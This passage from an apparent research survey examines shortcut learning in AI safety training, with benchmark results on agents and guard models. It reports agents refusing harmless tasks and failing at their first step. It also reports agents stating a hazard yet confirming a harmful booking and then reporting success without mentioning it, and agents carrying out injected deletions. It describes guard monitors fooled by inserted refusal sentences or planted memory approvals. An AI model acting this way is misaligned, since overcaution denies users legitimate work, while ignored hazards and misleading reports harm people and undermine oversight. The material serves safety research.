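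where *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely. If all four answers are refusals that earn full marks, every advantage is zero and the reward teaches the model nothing from that prompt. It makes no difference whether the model refused because of the user's intent or because of the word "exploit". An agent that followed the cue rule on the 1,000 terminal tasks would stop learning for the same reason.

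The explanation of why the shortcuts come first is weaker. Liu and colleagues base it on a simplified linear model and call it a heuristic analysis. They argue that surface features vary little between examples, so they receive more consistent updates than intent does. A surface feature is enough to predict refusals because they are nearly identical. It can't predict the correct answers in mathematics, which differ, so the remaining error keeps the model learning. This argument assumes that almost every target answer is a refusal, so it doesn't cover training sets with many harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) provides some indirect support, with evidence that the formulaic statement at the start of a refusal contributes significantly to false alarms.

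### The same words with a different purpose

Liu and colleagues also ran a paired test to check whether particular words were responsible for the rising false alarms. They produced a harmless version of each of 150 harmful requests, keeping the sensitive words but changing the purpose to something like teaching or defensive programming. A 7-billion-parameter model with standard GRPO training resisted 98.67% of the harmful requests and refused 94.67% of the harmless ones.

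This is strong evidence that the model could not separate the two sets, but weaker evidence that the words were the reason. The paired prompts shared a topic as well as vocabulary, and no comparison set covered the same topics without the sensitive words. The scoring was also strict, because an answer with an unnecessary warning counted as a refusal. The model still solved 91.8% of a set of hard maths problems, compared with 92.8% before safety training, so it was not refusing everything. The standard model also seems to have had no harmless prompts in its safety training, in which case it could have earned the highest possible score there by refusing anything sensitive.

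To find the words that mattered, the researchers started from a refusal the model had already written. They replaced one token of the request at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) with a neutral placeholder, and measured how much the probability of that refusal changed. The score for token *i* is

*S*<sub>*i*</sub> = | average over *t* of [log *p*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | request with token *i* masked) − log *p*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | full request)] |

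where *y*<sub>*t*</sub> is the *t*-th token of the refusal. They averaged the scores over three versions of the template. A high score means that the refusal depends on the token, but not that the dependence is a mistake. "Steal" would probably score highly in the filing cabinet request, and it should.

The fix has two parts. In the first, GPT-4o wrote a harmless request for each harmful one, using up to 15 of the highest-scoring tokens, and the model lost reward if it refused the harmless request. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 220 of these harmless requests alongside 400 harmful ones. The second part blocks the model's attention to the template and trains the model to give the same safe answer without attending to it.

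With both parts, the model refused 32.67% of the harmless twins and still resisted 98.00% of the harmful requests. That test is biased towards the fix because the same procedure generated the twins and the training data. But the average false alarm rate also fell, from 74.3% to 31.0%, on three public sets of harmless requests that sound sensitive. That rate was 1.7% before safety training, so much of the problem remained.

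Masking may explain only part of the drop in false alarms. In a comparison using fine-tuning, harmless requests built around randomly chosen tokens reduced false alarms from 48.7% to 35.3%, while those built around high-scoring tokens reduced them to 28.0%. But resistance to harmful requests fell further with random tokens, from 90.2% to 80.2%, compared with 85.9% for high-scoring tokens.

Removing one shortcut also strengthened the other. When the researchers used the harmless requests without the second part of the fix, the template gap grew from 6.5 to 12.9 points. Similarly, a developer who balanced the word "prod" across safe and dangerous tasks would need to test for other cues, because the agent might have switched to one of them, such as the name of the server.

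### When a sign of safety hides the harm

A cue can also make something dangerous look safe. Many developers use a separate guard model to label each reply harmful or harmless. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined two data sets for training guard models. In WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the 21,286 replies to harmful requests were refusals, all labeled harmless. In the other data set, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled harmful. The safe replies in such data sets often come from models that tend to refuse, and the harmful ones from models that don't.

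But a reply can contain a refusal and still give harmful help. The researchers inserted a sentence of refusal into harmful replies and changed nothing else. At least one of three such sentences changed the verdict of a guard trained on WildGuardMix to "harmless" in 37.7% of cases. The guard had detected only 67.4% of the harmful replies without the added sentences, so they undid more than half of its detections. Three control sentences, including one about the capital of France, changed the verdict in only 0.7% of cases.

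The effect appeared to varying degrees in most of the nine guards tested, and smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family. Two guards were trained on a data set with more varied safe replies, such as explanations of the harm and offers of other help. Refusal sentences changed their verdicts in 5.6% and 4.9% of cases, barely more than control sentences did. The guards also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the data made these two more resistant.

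The cue was broader than a keyword, since a fragment of the sentence that expressed no refusal had no effect and fuller refusals had larger effects. Feng and colleagues also identified internal components in each guard, at most 8.6% of the total, that contributed to the shortcut. Switching these off in seven guards lowered the average rate of changed verdicts from 16.4% to 3.4% and had little effect on the guards' ability to detect harm or recognise real refusals.

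A monitor that reviews an agent's commands could have the same weakness. If the safe logs in its training data usually contained a sentence such as "I have confirmed that there is a backup", it might learn to accept the sentence without looking for the command that checked for the backup. Liu and colleagues used a guard from the Llama Guard family to score resistance to harmful requests, so the guard's errors could also have affected their results. Human annotators agreed with it on 98.7% of sampled replies from the study's final model, so any distortion in that model's scores was probably small.

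### Refusing the defenders

The experiments above used requests that researchers had selected or written. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests that students sent to language models during a competition to defend computer networks against professional attackers. The three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests, a figure that includes vague answers without practical detail.

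The models refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others, a ratio of 2.72. The two groups contained different requests about different tasks, although Campbell and colleagues describe them as semantically equivalent. The models may have been reacting to the task, since somebody analysing malware is more likely to use such words than somebody reading a log file.

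Campbell and colleagues' follow-up analysis is also evidence against a simple keyword rule. They trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. A classifier that saw only the keywords and any statements of authorisation scored 0.572, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while one that used a numerical summary of the whole request scored 0.827. The reported percentages imply that only about 5% of requests contained a keyword, and that these account for roughly 38 of the 291 refusals. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models refused requests whose overall meaning was close to harmful material. Refusing on that basis is still a shortcut if it ignores the purpose of the request, but deleting one word would not reveal it. An agent might similarly be careful with anything that resembles work on a live system, in which case renaming a "prod" folder would have little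 effect.

The models refused more often when the student claimed to have permission. They refused 21.8% of requests in which the student mentioned being on the defending team or otherwise authorised, and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers reworded the first group to remove these statements, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This comparison is better evidence because the tasks stayed the same. Attackers often claim to have permission, so the models may have learned to treat the claim as suspicious. Developers commonly tell agents what they are authorised to do, and Campbell and colleagues warn that this could make an agent refuse more.

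### Agents that failed before they started

Other safety training teaches models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, studied two such defences, StruQ and SecAlign, which fine-tune a model on examples with and without attacks. In these examples, the attacks usually come late in the prompt. When the researchers put two harmless exam questions in one prompt, a Llama 3 model with StruQ refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Without StruQ, the rates were 0.5% and 4%. One might expect some effect like this from training a model to ignore added instructions.

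Suspicious words had less consistent effects. The researchers tested five separate filters on harmless prompts with and without words common in attacks. Removing the words lowered one filter's refusal rate from 53.9% to 23.8%, but lowered another's only from 87.6% to 86.7%. A Mistral model with SecAlign refused none of the prompts that contained the words.

In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) applied the same defences to agents with tools. They gave the agents 97 harmless tasks involving office files, banking, travel and messages, with at most ten steps per task. They recorded each agent's first step, before it had read any outside content.

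| Model | Valid first step | Refusal | Malformed output | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 96.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 22.7% | 8.2% | 69.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1, Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral, no defence | 97.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 23.7% | 5.2% | 71.1% | 14.4% |
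| Mistral, SecAlign | 53.6% | 46.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

With StruQ or SecAlign, agents failed at the first step on about 46% to 77% of tasks, compared with 2% to 3% without a defence. One agent with SecAlign was asked to find a quarterly report in a folder and responded that it could not access files, although its instructions listed the tools for doing so. Failures could repeat because the software around the agent kept prompting it to try again. With SecAlign, the Mistral agent ran out of steps on 99% of the tasks.

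Li and Zhao attribute these results to shortcut learning, but most of the StruQ failures were malformed outputs, and fine-tuning might instead have damaged the model's ability to write commands in the required form. The researchers removed StruQ's special tags before reading the outputs, and a manual check found that most of the failures were not caused by the model learning a format the software didn't accept. The Llama 3 agent with StruQ went on to complete 80.4% of its tasks, so it evidently recovered from most of its bad starts. The SecAlign refusals look more like false alarms, but a request to find a report contains no obvious attack cue, and the experiment doesn't identify what the model was reacting to.

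Meta SecAlign, Meta's version of the defence, kept 94.8% of first steps valid and completed nearly as many tasks as an undefended Llama 3. Training against injection therefore doesn't have to damage an agent in this way.

A second test used 289 attacks and 61 harmless technical texts. The undefended Llama 3 model refused 82.7% of the attacks and none of the harmless texts. With StruQ, it refused 37.4% of the attacks and 70.5% of the harmless texts. With SecAlign, it refused 26.7% of the attacks and 24.6% of the harmless texts. Many of the missed attacks were indirect or disguised. In one example, the undefended model refused an indirectly worded request to delete a user's account, while the StruQ version carried out the deletion.

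These figures greatly exaggerate the effect of the defences. Li and Zhao chose 160 of the attacks because undefended models refused them and defended models did not, and the other 129 because they got past several defences. They chose the harmless texts because defended models wrongly refused them. They acknowledge that the set is for finding kinds of failure, not for estimating how common they are. On a broader set of 1,000 prompts, Meta SecAlign refused fewer attacks than its undefended base model (68.0% against 79.6%), but it also wrongly refused slightly fewer harmless prompts.

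The set is more useful for comparing the cues that models learn. Llama 3 trained with SecAlign refused one of 30 harmless texts that used words such as "override" in a general context, but 14 of 31 that used such words and dealt with security. With StruQ, it refused about 70% of each group. The two defences seem to have trained the same model to respond to different cues, so a test built around one agent's cue could miss another's.

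### Misses and false alarms together

A model that has only become more cautious should have fewer misses and more false alarms. A model that relies on the cue should make few errors of either kind when the cue and the harm occur together, and more of both when one occurs without the other, as in the terminal example.

The standard model in the paired test roughly fits this pattern. It did almost perfectly on ordinary safety tests, but it refused nearly all the harmless twins, and its resistance to harmful requests fell by 6.5 points on average without the template. But these errors involved two different cues, so a cleaner test would vary a single cue and the harm independently.

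In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) built such a test with 600 requests. Each had a background sentence that sounded either alarming or neutral, followed by a question that was either harmful or harmless to answer. Across 12 models, those with fewer misses mostly had more false alarms. When the background and the question conflicted, Llama 3 8B had misses in 18% of cases and false alarms in 65%, while a DeepSeek model of the same size had 84% and 9%. Differences in general caution could explain much of this pattern.

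The sum of the two rates is more informative. A model that relied only on the background would get every conflicting request wrong, so its rates would total 200%. A model that refused at random, regardless of the request, would total 100%. The 12 models' totals ranged from 58% to 92%, so all gave more weight to the question than to the background. The researchers call the failure "consequence-blindness", but the models were only partly blind to consequences. This matches the earlier expectation that a recent model would use a cue without relying on it completely.

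Wu and colleagues also compared an instruction about safety in general with one about consequences. With the consequence instruction, Qwen2.5-7B complied with fewer harmful requests in persuasive wording (27.0% against 35.0%) and answered slightly more harmless requests (50.0% against 45.7%). Better use of the consequences should reduce both kinds of error in this way. The consequence instruction did not help against two other kinds of attack.

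Even a chat model that judged all of these requests correctly might not foresee the effects of its actions. In nearly all of these experiments, the evidence of harm is in the request itself, and the model has to judge the user's intent. But destructive actions often follow from well-meant requests. An agent told to "clear out the old exports" would permanently delete the data if there were no other copy, and it can't tell from the wording whether there is one. Training a model to refuse bad requests gives it practice in judging intent, but little in checking what its actions would do.

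## Tests of language-model agents facing hazards with and without warning signs

Several newer tests give agents well-meant requests and put the evidence of harm in the environment, where an agent would also find out that a file has no backup. The researchers tested finished models and did not control which warning signs accompanied danger during training. Their results therefore show how agents' behavior changes with how clearly a hazard is marked, but not whether training on marked hazards is the cause.

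### Two harmless screens, one harmful booking

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, built 600 office scenarios in which the instruction and each screen are harmless alone but dangerous together. In one, a colleague emails to ask for a spa session for Mei Lin. The session page lists a hot tub at 40 °C. According to her client record, Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. No page contains both facts or mentions a conflict. The agent has to read the email, find the session on the spa's website, fill in a form and confirm the booking, which takes at least 10 to 12 steps. The website also offers a safe alternative.

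Each scenario has a benign twin in which one fact about the item is different (the tub is at 32 °C), so the same booking is safe. The twin distinguishes an agent that notices the danger from one that refuses everything or can't use the website. Another version uses the same pages as the harmful one but adds a sentence to the user's instruction stating that Mei is pregnant, what her temperature limit is and how hot the tub is. A program reads the result from the website's log, without a judge model. Two human annotators reviewed a sample of 36 of the 150 underlying rules. Neither would have made any of the harmful bookings, and they would have completed all but one of the benign ones.

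| Model | Harmful bookings, danger only on screen | Harmful bookings, danger stated by user | Benign twins completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, no thinking | 91.6% | 10.9% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, thinking | 47.3% | 1.6% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no thinking | 78.0% | 7.4% | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, thinking | 51.9% | 2.1% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, no thinking | 70.9% | 16.9% | 94.4% |
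| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, thinking | 17.5% | 1.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, low effort | 3.6% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.4% |

Zhou and colleagues tested six general models from developers other than Anthropic and OpenAI, four of them both with and without thinking (written reasoning before each action). Across these ten configurations, agents made the harmful booking in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs when the danger appeared only on screen, and in 1.1% to 22.0% when the user stated it. They completed at least 91.8% of the benign twins, so they were able to do the tasks and not generally reluctant to act. Two models trained specifically to operate computers made little use of the user's warning. OpenCUA-32B, for example, made the harmful booking in 82.2% of runs without the warning and 71.6% with it.

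The Claude and GPT models made harmful bookings in at most 3.6% of runs, but this was partly because they did less. Three of their five configurations completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the benign twins. GPT-6.1-sol at high effort made almost no harmful bookings because it ran out of steps in 93% of the runs with a hazard. The low-effort settings in the table are more impressive, although Claude Opus 5.5 still raised false alarms in 20.9% of the benign twins, stopping without booking.

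The results for the other general models match the earlier prediction that a recent model would take some care with unmarked hazards and much more with marked ones. But the user's sentence both warns the agent and puts the two facts next to each other, so the agent no longer has to find and combine them. Thinking reduced harmful bookings in all four models tested with and without it, which suggests that combining the facts was part of the difficulty. Some of the gap between the two conditions therefore probably comes from the reasoning required rather than from cues.

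### Writing down the danger and confirming anyway

In the main results, the website or mail program showed the agent the decisive fact about the person in at least 99.3% of the general models' runs. Zhou and colleagues also showed models the same pages outside the task and asked whether to proceed. With thinking, the models answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful bookings and 9% to 15% of the benign ones. As agents, they still made 18% to 51% of the harmful bookings, including many they answered "stop" to outside the task. Those "stop" answers covered 81% to 89% of the harmful bookings they made.

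Many agents also recognized the problem during the task. One wrote that an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, added "Hmm. This is a potential safety issue", and then confirmed the scan. The 1017 build of DeepSeek, at its default thinking effort, had stated the conflict in 81% to 87% of the runs that ended in a harmful booking. The figure was at least 63% to 69% for the earlier build, 62% for Qwen3.8-Max and 50% for GLM-5.3-Flash. After booking, the agents usually reported success without mentioning the danger.

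These percentages exclude runs in which an agent stated the conflict and stopped. With those runs included, roughly half of the earlier DeepSeek build's runs with a stated conflict ended in the harmful booking, compared with about a fifth for the 1017 build. So writing down the danger often helps, but it doesn't reliably prevent the harmful booking.

This is evidence against a pure cue account, in which an agent fails because it sees no familiar sign that a task is dangerous. If that account were right, the agent should treat the MRI scan as routine. An agent that describes the danger to the patient has recognized the hazard without such a cue, but fails to act on what it recognized.

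The cue account better explains the behavior of agents that act without thinking. The earlier DeepSeek build, run without thinking, did not mention the fact about the person in 98.8% of its harmful bookings. When asked about the pages directly, models without thinking answered "stop" for 62% to 73% of the harmful bookings but also for 38% to 44% of the benign ones, so they recognized the danger poorly even when the question drew attention to it.

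Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of what an agent has recognized. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) found that models' explanations left out some factors that substantially changed their decisions. The SEAM agents do the reverse and mention a factor that doesn't change their decision. A model might write about danger when reviewing a medical record without this having much connection to its choice of action. But the models' answers to the direct question point to the same gap, and that evidence doesn't depend on reading their reasoning.

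Zhou and colleagues paused runs of the earlier DeepSeek build one click before the booking and asked the agent whether to go ahead. The question reduced harmful bookings by only 5.3 percentage points with thinking off and 11.5 points with it on. The agent answered "stop" in 29% to 45% of harmful cases when the fact about the person was in the website's own record, but in only 2% to 14% when it had read the fact in an email several screens earlier. An agent may recognize a hazard when it reads about it but no longer take it into account when it acts. The equivalent for a terminal agent would be to check for backups, find none, spend ten steps on something else and then delete the database.

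In 2025, Tang and colleagues found a similar gap between knowledge and action. Agents nearly always knew a risk in the abstract but rarely avoided it. For example, models readily agreed that running "sudo rm -rf /*", which tries to delete everything on a machine, was dangerous. The size of the gap had almost no correlation with a model's general ability (−0.06), and DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, had a similar gap. SEAM has more relevant evidence about reasoning because it compares the same current models with and without thinking. In Tang and colleagues' tests, agents used more of their knowledge when prompted to. Adding safety guidelines to the instructions raised the share of completely safe actions from 18.3% to 55.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 15.6% to 69.2% for DeepSeek-R1. Having the same model review an abstract description of each proposed action raised the share further,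 to 79.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 78.1% for DeepSeek-R1. Another language model graded the safety of these actions.

### The same warning in a different place

SEAM has two further versions that separate the content of a warning from its location. One puts the warning sentence in the colleague's email, which the agent reads on screen, and the other puts it in the user's instruction as a quotation from the colleague. The table gives the harmful bookings for the earlier DeepSeek build in the cases that allow a direct comparison.

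| Where the warning appears | No thinking | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 78.0% | 51.9% |
| In the colleague's email | 58.3% | 16.4% |
| In the user's instruction, quoting the colleague | 14.4% | 1.9% |
| In the user's instruction, in the user's own words | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Moving the warning from the email to the instruction made a large difference, while changing who gave it made little. If the agents were reacting only to alarming words, the warning should have worked about equally well in both places. The result could reflect a subtler shortcut. Chat models learn to refuse mainly from examples of harmful requests, so they may have learned to be careful when the danger is in the request.

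Another result suggests that safety training isn't the main reason. Zhou and colleagues replaced some of the safety limits with spending limits, such as a cap of £250 per tour. When the spending limit appeared only on screen, the earlier DeepSeek build exceeded it in 100% of runs without thinking and 92.6% with thinking, compared with 82.3% and 52.6% for the matching safety limits. So the agents neglected on-screen facts in general, but paid somewhat more attention to those about safety. Most of the page text reached the agents only as an image, while the instruction was ordinary text, so the difference between on-screen limits and limits in the instruction might be smaller for an agent in a terminal.

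Telling the agent to look for danger helped less than naming the specific danger. When the earlier DeepSeek build was also instructed to check the screen for anything unsafe before acting, the share of harmful bookings it made fell from 77.6% to 55.5% when it did not think first, and from 50.0% to 28.3% when it did. Its completion rate on the benign twins fell by 5.4 and 2.7 percentage points, respectively.

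In the scenarios closest to an unlisted backup, the fact about the person was in a separate email that the task gave no reason to open. Zhou and colleagues left these scenarios out of their main results. The earlier DeepSeek build opened the email in 6% of runs with thinking on and in none with thinking off, and it made the harmful booking more than 90% of the time in both settings. The 1017 build with thinking on opened the email in 48% of runs. It made the harmful booking in 14% of those runs and in 88% of the rest. The agent may have been more careful in other ways in the runs where it opened the email, so opening it might not account for the whole difference. Still, the consequence rule requires an agent to look for evidence without being prompted, and at least one current model did so in about half of its runs.

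### Correct scripts that destroy files

*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on harms closer to destructive actions than SEAM's dangerous bookings, including deleted files and corrupted data. In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file to another, renumbers the lines, and can be run repeatedly without appending the same content twice. One solution empties the source file after copying it. The script then passes every test of the requested behavior, but it has erased a file that the user never asked it to change. The command that empties the file is a few punctuation marks and a file name, so it lacks the familiar warning sign of `rm -rf`.

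The agents were Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. On average, their scripts completed 95.1% of the 150 tasks correctly, but only 37.0% without the harm that each task was designed to detect. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the second measure, at 44.7%.

These figures don't estimate how often coding agents cause damage, because the tasks were selected for leading agents to cause harm. To make each task, a language model revised an ordinary request up to five times, until one of four other agents completed it and caused harm. Chen and colleagues then kept the 150 highest-rated of 1,046 such cases. The results show that requests that lead weaker agents to cause harm often lead stronger ones to do so too. Human reviewers judged 21 of 25 sampled tasks valid, so some of the recorded harms may come from faulty tasks.

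The tests only suggest a connection with shortcuts, because they record what happened to the files, not whether the agent realized that the second one mattered, and they include no version with a warning. Researchers could easily add one, for example by naming the second file "only_copy.txt" and adjusting the request to match. If the agents then preserved the file much more often, they would be relying on its name when they could have asked about the file or left it alone.

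### High stakes without extra caution

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is safe to carry out, and the other differs in one respect that should make the agent refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%. In the high-stakes category, the 17 models scored between 6.7% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) and 53.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro).

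Missed hazards explain only part of these low scores. Claude Opus 4.7 handled both tasks correctly in 48.1% of the high-stakes pairs. When it handled the safe task correctly, it also held back on the dangerous one 77.5% of the time. These figures imply that it failed roughly 40% of the safe tasks, whether through false alarms or lack of skill. When DeepSeek V4 Pro handled the safe task correctly, it held back on the dangerous one only 10.0% of the time, so its low score is mostly due to missed hazards.

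A comparison across all the categories bears more directly on the consequence rule. An agent that paid attention to consequences should be more careful with actions it can't undo. Half the pairs ask the agent to change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the other half ask only for information. When the agent should have held back, the models did so 58.5% of the time on tasks that would change something and 61.8% of the time on tasks that would not. But the two halves contain different tasks, and not every change is irreversible, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference in caution.

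Here too, agents often went ahead despite having evidence of the problem. In the categories where the problem emerges during the task, a tool had already displayed it in 74% of the failures. GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. The embargoed document is especially hard to explain with a cue account, because the warning was explicit and the model repeated it.

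### A warning label on a tool

*Weighing the Envelope* (Han, 2026) attaches the warning to a tool. Han gave agents a harmful tool that was described as summarizing the computer's status but actually fetched a hidden command, ran it and sent private files to an attacker. A harmless tool had the same name and description but did return the summary. In separate experiments, agents received one of the two tools, with or without a warning label, and an ordinary request to check the system. Each figure below comes from 180 runs across three agent programs and three language models.

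| | Used the harmful tool | Used the harmless tool |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 90.6% | 92.8% |
| Warning label | 9.4% | 51.7% |

Without the label, the agents treated the two tools almost identically, as expected, since only the code behind them differed. With the label, they used the harmless tool much more often than the harmful one, so they were responding partly to the real danger. But the label also cut use of the harmless tool by almost half, which was a false alarm because that tool's effects had not changed.

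A further experiment offered both kinds of tool at once, under different names. The label cut use of the harmful tool from 82.2% to 2.2% and use of the harmless one from 82.8% to 38.3%. With the label, the agents avoided both tools in 111 of 180 runs, up from 30, and got the information with ordinary shell commands, so the drop in use of the harmful tool doesn't by itself show that they had learned to identify it. They still completed 96.1% of the tasks, compared with 100% without the label. Avoiding a tool has little effect on task completion when there is another way to do the job, but an agent that needs to free up disk space may have no alternative to deleting something.

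The label contained instructions to inspect the tool's code before using it, and to treat the tool as high-risk and leave it alone if the code was unreadable. Han compared this label with two others in one of the agent programs. The full label reduced use of the harmful tool to 10.0%. A shorter label with only an instruction to check the tool's origin left it at 86.7%, and a placeholder of the same length and format as the full label left it at 96.7%. The agents were therefore responding to the label's instructions and not just to its presence, which is encouraging because it means a developer can prompt an agent to check consequences. The false alarms resulted from combining that prompt with an order to refuse when in doubt.

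The response to the label varied greatly between models. With both tools available and the harmful one labelled, agents running on DeepSeek used the harmless tool in 5.0% of runs, while two of the three agent programs running on MiniMax always used it. A false sign of safety could also undo much of the label's benefit. When Han planted a record in the agent's memory saying that the user had already approved the harmful tool, use of that tool rose from 9.4% to 61.7% despite the label.

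False warnings can also stop agents from doing legitimate work. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) found that making agents more cautious can make them more likely to accept invented reasons for not acting. Explicit warning language seemed to contribute, but its effect varied by model and task. In publishing tasks, the consequences of the requested action also seemed to matter, which a rule based only on words wouldn't explain. Agents completed more legitimate work when they checked warnings against independent records, provided those records were available and trustworthy.

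### Giveaways in agent data

Data sets of agent behavior can contain cues that give away the label, like those that partial-input baselines exposed in language inference. In *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) generated 12,536 records of agents using tools, to train and test monitors that detect attackers' hidden instructions. The records fall into four groups: ordinary work, successful attacks, attacks that the agent resisted, and legitimate work that looks suspicious. Each record is set in a simulated "world" with a fictional user, company and contacts.

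Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested a method that ignores everything the agent did. It looks up a test record's world in the training data and predicts the most common group there. It put 84.5% of test records in the correct group out of four, while always answering "successful attack" would have been right about 44% of the time. The method worked because separate jobs generated the groups in parallel, and in four of the five subject areas most jobs unintentionally drew their own sets of worlds, so a record's world was a clue to its group. In the fifth area, email, the jobs shared one set of worlds, and the method was right only 45.1% of the time.

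A monitor trained on this data could learn which fictional employees tend to suffer attacks and would do very well on the standard test set. An agent trained on hazards could learn a similar shortcut if one script generated the dangerous companies and another generated the safe ones. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend replacing the names with placeholders or testing only on worlds that don't appear in the training data. Either method would also work for simulated companies in agent training.

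Suspicious words such as "transfer" and "audit" were a weaker sign of a successful attack. At least one of 26 listed terms appeared in 71.0% of the successful attacks and 23.9% of the ordinary records, but also in 94.7% of the resisted attacks and 97.3% of the legitimate records that looked suspicious. A monitor that flagged every record containing a listed term would have a false alarm rate of 24% on the ordinary records alone and about 55% on all three groups without a successful attack.

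A language model that reviewed the records made the same mistake as a keyword rule. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 legitimate but suspicious-looking records, and often classified them as malicious. But a manual check of 1,200 records from all the groups found that 99.6% had correct labels. The model's mistakes are a reason to be wary of agent tests in which a language model decides whether an action was dangerous, and to prefer logs and file checks like those in SEAM and VeriHarm-Bench where possible.

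*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) found the same problem outside synthetic records, in cases from AgentDojo, a widely used test of attacks on agents. The attack templates put a particular tag around the injected text, and the tag appeared in all 352 unsafe cases and 321 of the 868 safe ones. Of the 51 tool names, 40 occurred only in safe cases or only in unsafe ones. Relying on the tag is not clearly a mistake, because it shows that the text came from outside. Relying on the tool names is harder to defend, because predictions based on them failed in subject areas left out of the training data.

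### Swapping only the label

The most direct test of over-reliance on "prod" would change an environment's label from "production" to "staging" without changing the consequences of any action. A limited search found no such test of an AI agent. Han's test with a harmless tool comes close, because it changed the tool's label without changing its effects, but that label was an instruction to check rather than a name.

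*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes the most similar experiment with databases. Small open-weight models were given tasks on nine database systems, each with production and staging areas. The instructions, such as to clear old test data out of staging or to free up disk space, never mentioned the hazards. With standard settings, the share of trials in which protected data were permanently lost ranged from zero on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before dropping or emptying a table, to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. Across models, it ranged from 3.0% to 16.8%.

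A label test would have to rule out several causes of the losses. In 215 of the 392 trials with a loss, the agent had destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. One task made this likely by telling the agent to remove everything outside a list that omitted the backup. On a system called Valkey, every connection started in the production area, and in 23 of the 57 trials with a loss the agent ran a command there that was meant for staging. Those agents may have known that production data were valuable but been mistaken about which area they were in. Kaya and colleagues did not swap the names of the two areas, so their results can't show how much the names affected the agents' caution.

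A suitable test would need four versions of each task. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space, and the obvious way to do it is to delete a database of old orders. The database is called either "production" or "staging", and it either has a complete backup that somebody has successfully restored or has no other copy. Everything else stays the same. Let *c* be the share of runs in which the agent takes care, for example by asking first. The effect of the label is then

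*label effect with no backup* = *c*(production, no backup) − *c*(staging, no backup)

*label effect with a backup* = *c*(production, backup) − *c*(staging, backup)

The first measure is how much an agent's miss rate rises when the warning sign is absent, and the second is how much its false-alarm rate rises when the sign is present. An agent following the cue rule would score 100 percentage points on both, and one following the consequence rule would score zero.

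Several details could spoil the comparison. The name has to change everywhere the agent might find it, including server addresses and configuration files, or the agent may react to the inconsistency. The contents must be plausible under both names, which is difficult if a staging database holds the only copy of real customers' orders. The agent also needs conclusive evidence about whether the backup works. Without it, extra care in production is sensible, and the test would penalize good judgment. A third, neutral name such as "blue" would help show whether "production" makes the agent more careful or "staging" makes it less so.

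SEAM's results suggest also varying where the evidence appears. The state of the backup could appear next to the proposed deletion in one set of tasks and ten steps earlier in another, while in a third the agent would have to run a command to find it. The tester should also give a separate copy of the model the same information and ask whether the deletion is safe, to distinguish agents that miss the hazard from those that recognize it and proceed. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of runs where the agent takes care would require about 300 independent runs of each version by the usual statistical conventions, or perhaps fewer if the analysis compares matching tasks. Zhou and colleagues generate their pages from a single specification and check automatically that the versions differ only where intended. The same approach should work for a folder of files or a database.

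## Reports from deployed coding agents

There are no label-swap tests of commercial coding agents, so most of the evidence about them comes from their developers' safety reports and from users who have lost data. These sources describe agents in real use, but they seldom show why an agent acted as it did.

### Teaching an agent to leave the user's edits alone

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety training and tests, warns that simple instructions such as "clean the folder" can lead to dangerous commands such as git reset --hard, which discards changes that haven't been committed to the project's history. OpenAI had noticed that the models behind Codex, its coding agent, were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. For example, if the user changes a line in a file that the agent is rewriting,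 the agent finds text it didn't write, and the quickest way back to a familiar state is a reset that erases the user's work.

To prevent this, OpenAI added a simulated user to reinforcement learning. The user made conflicting edits while the model worked, and the model earned a reward if it didn't revert them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) and *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describe the same training for two earlier models.

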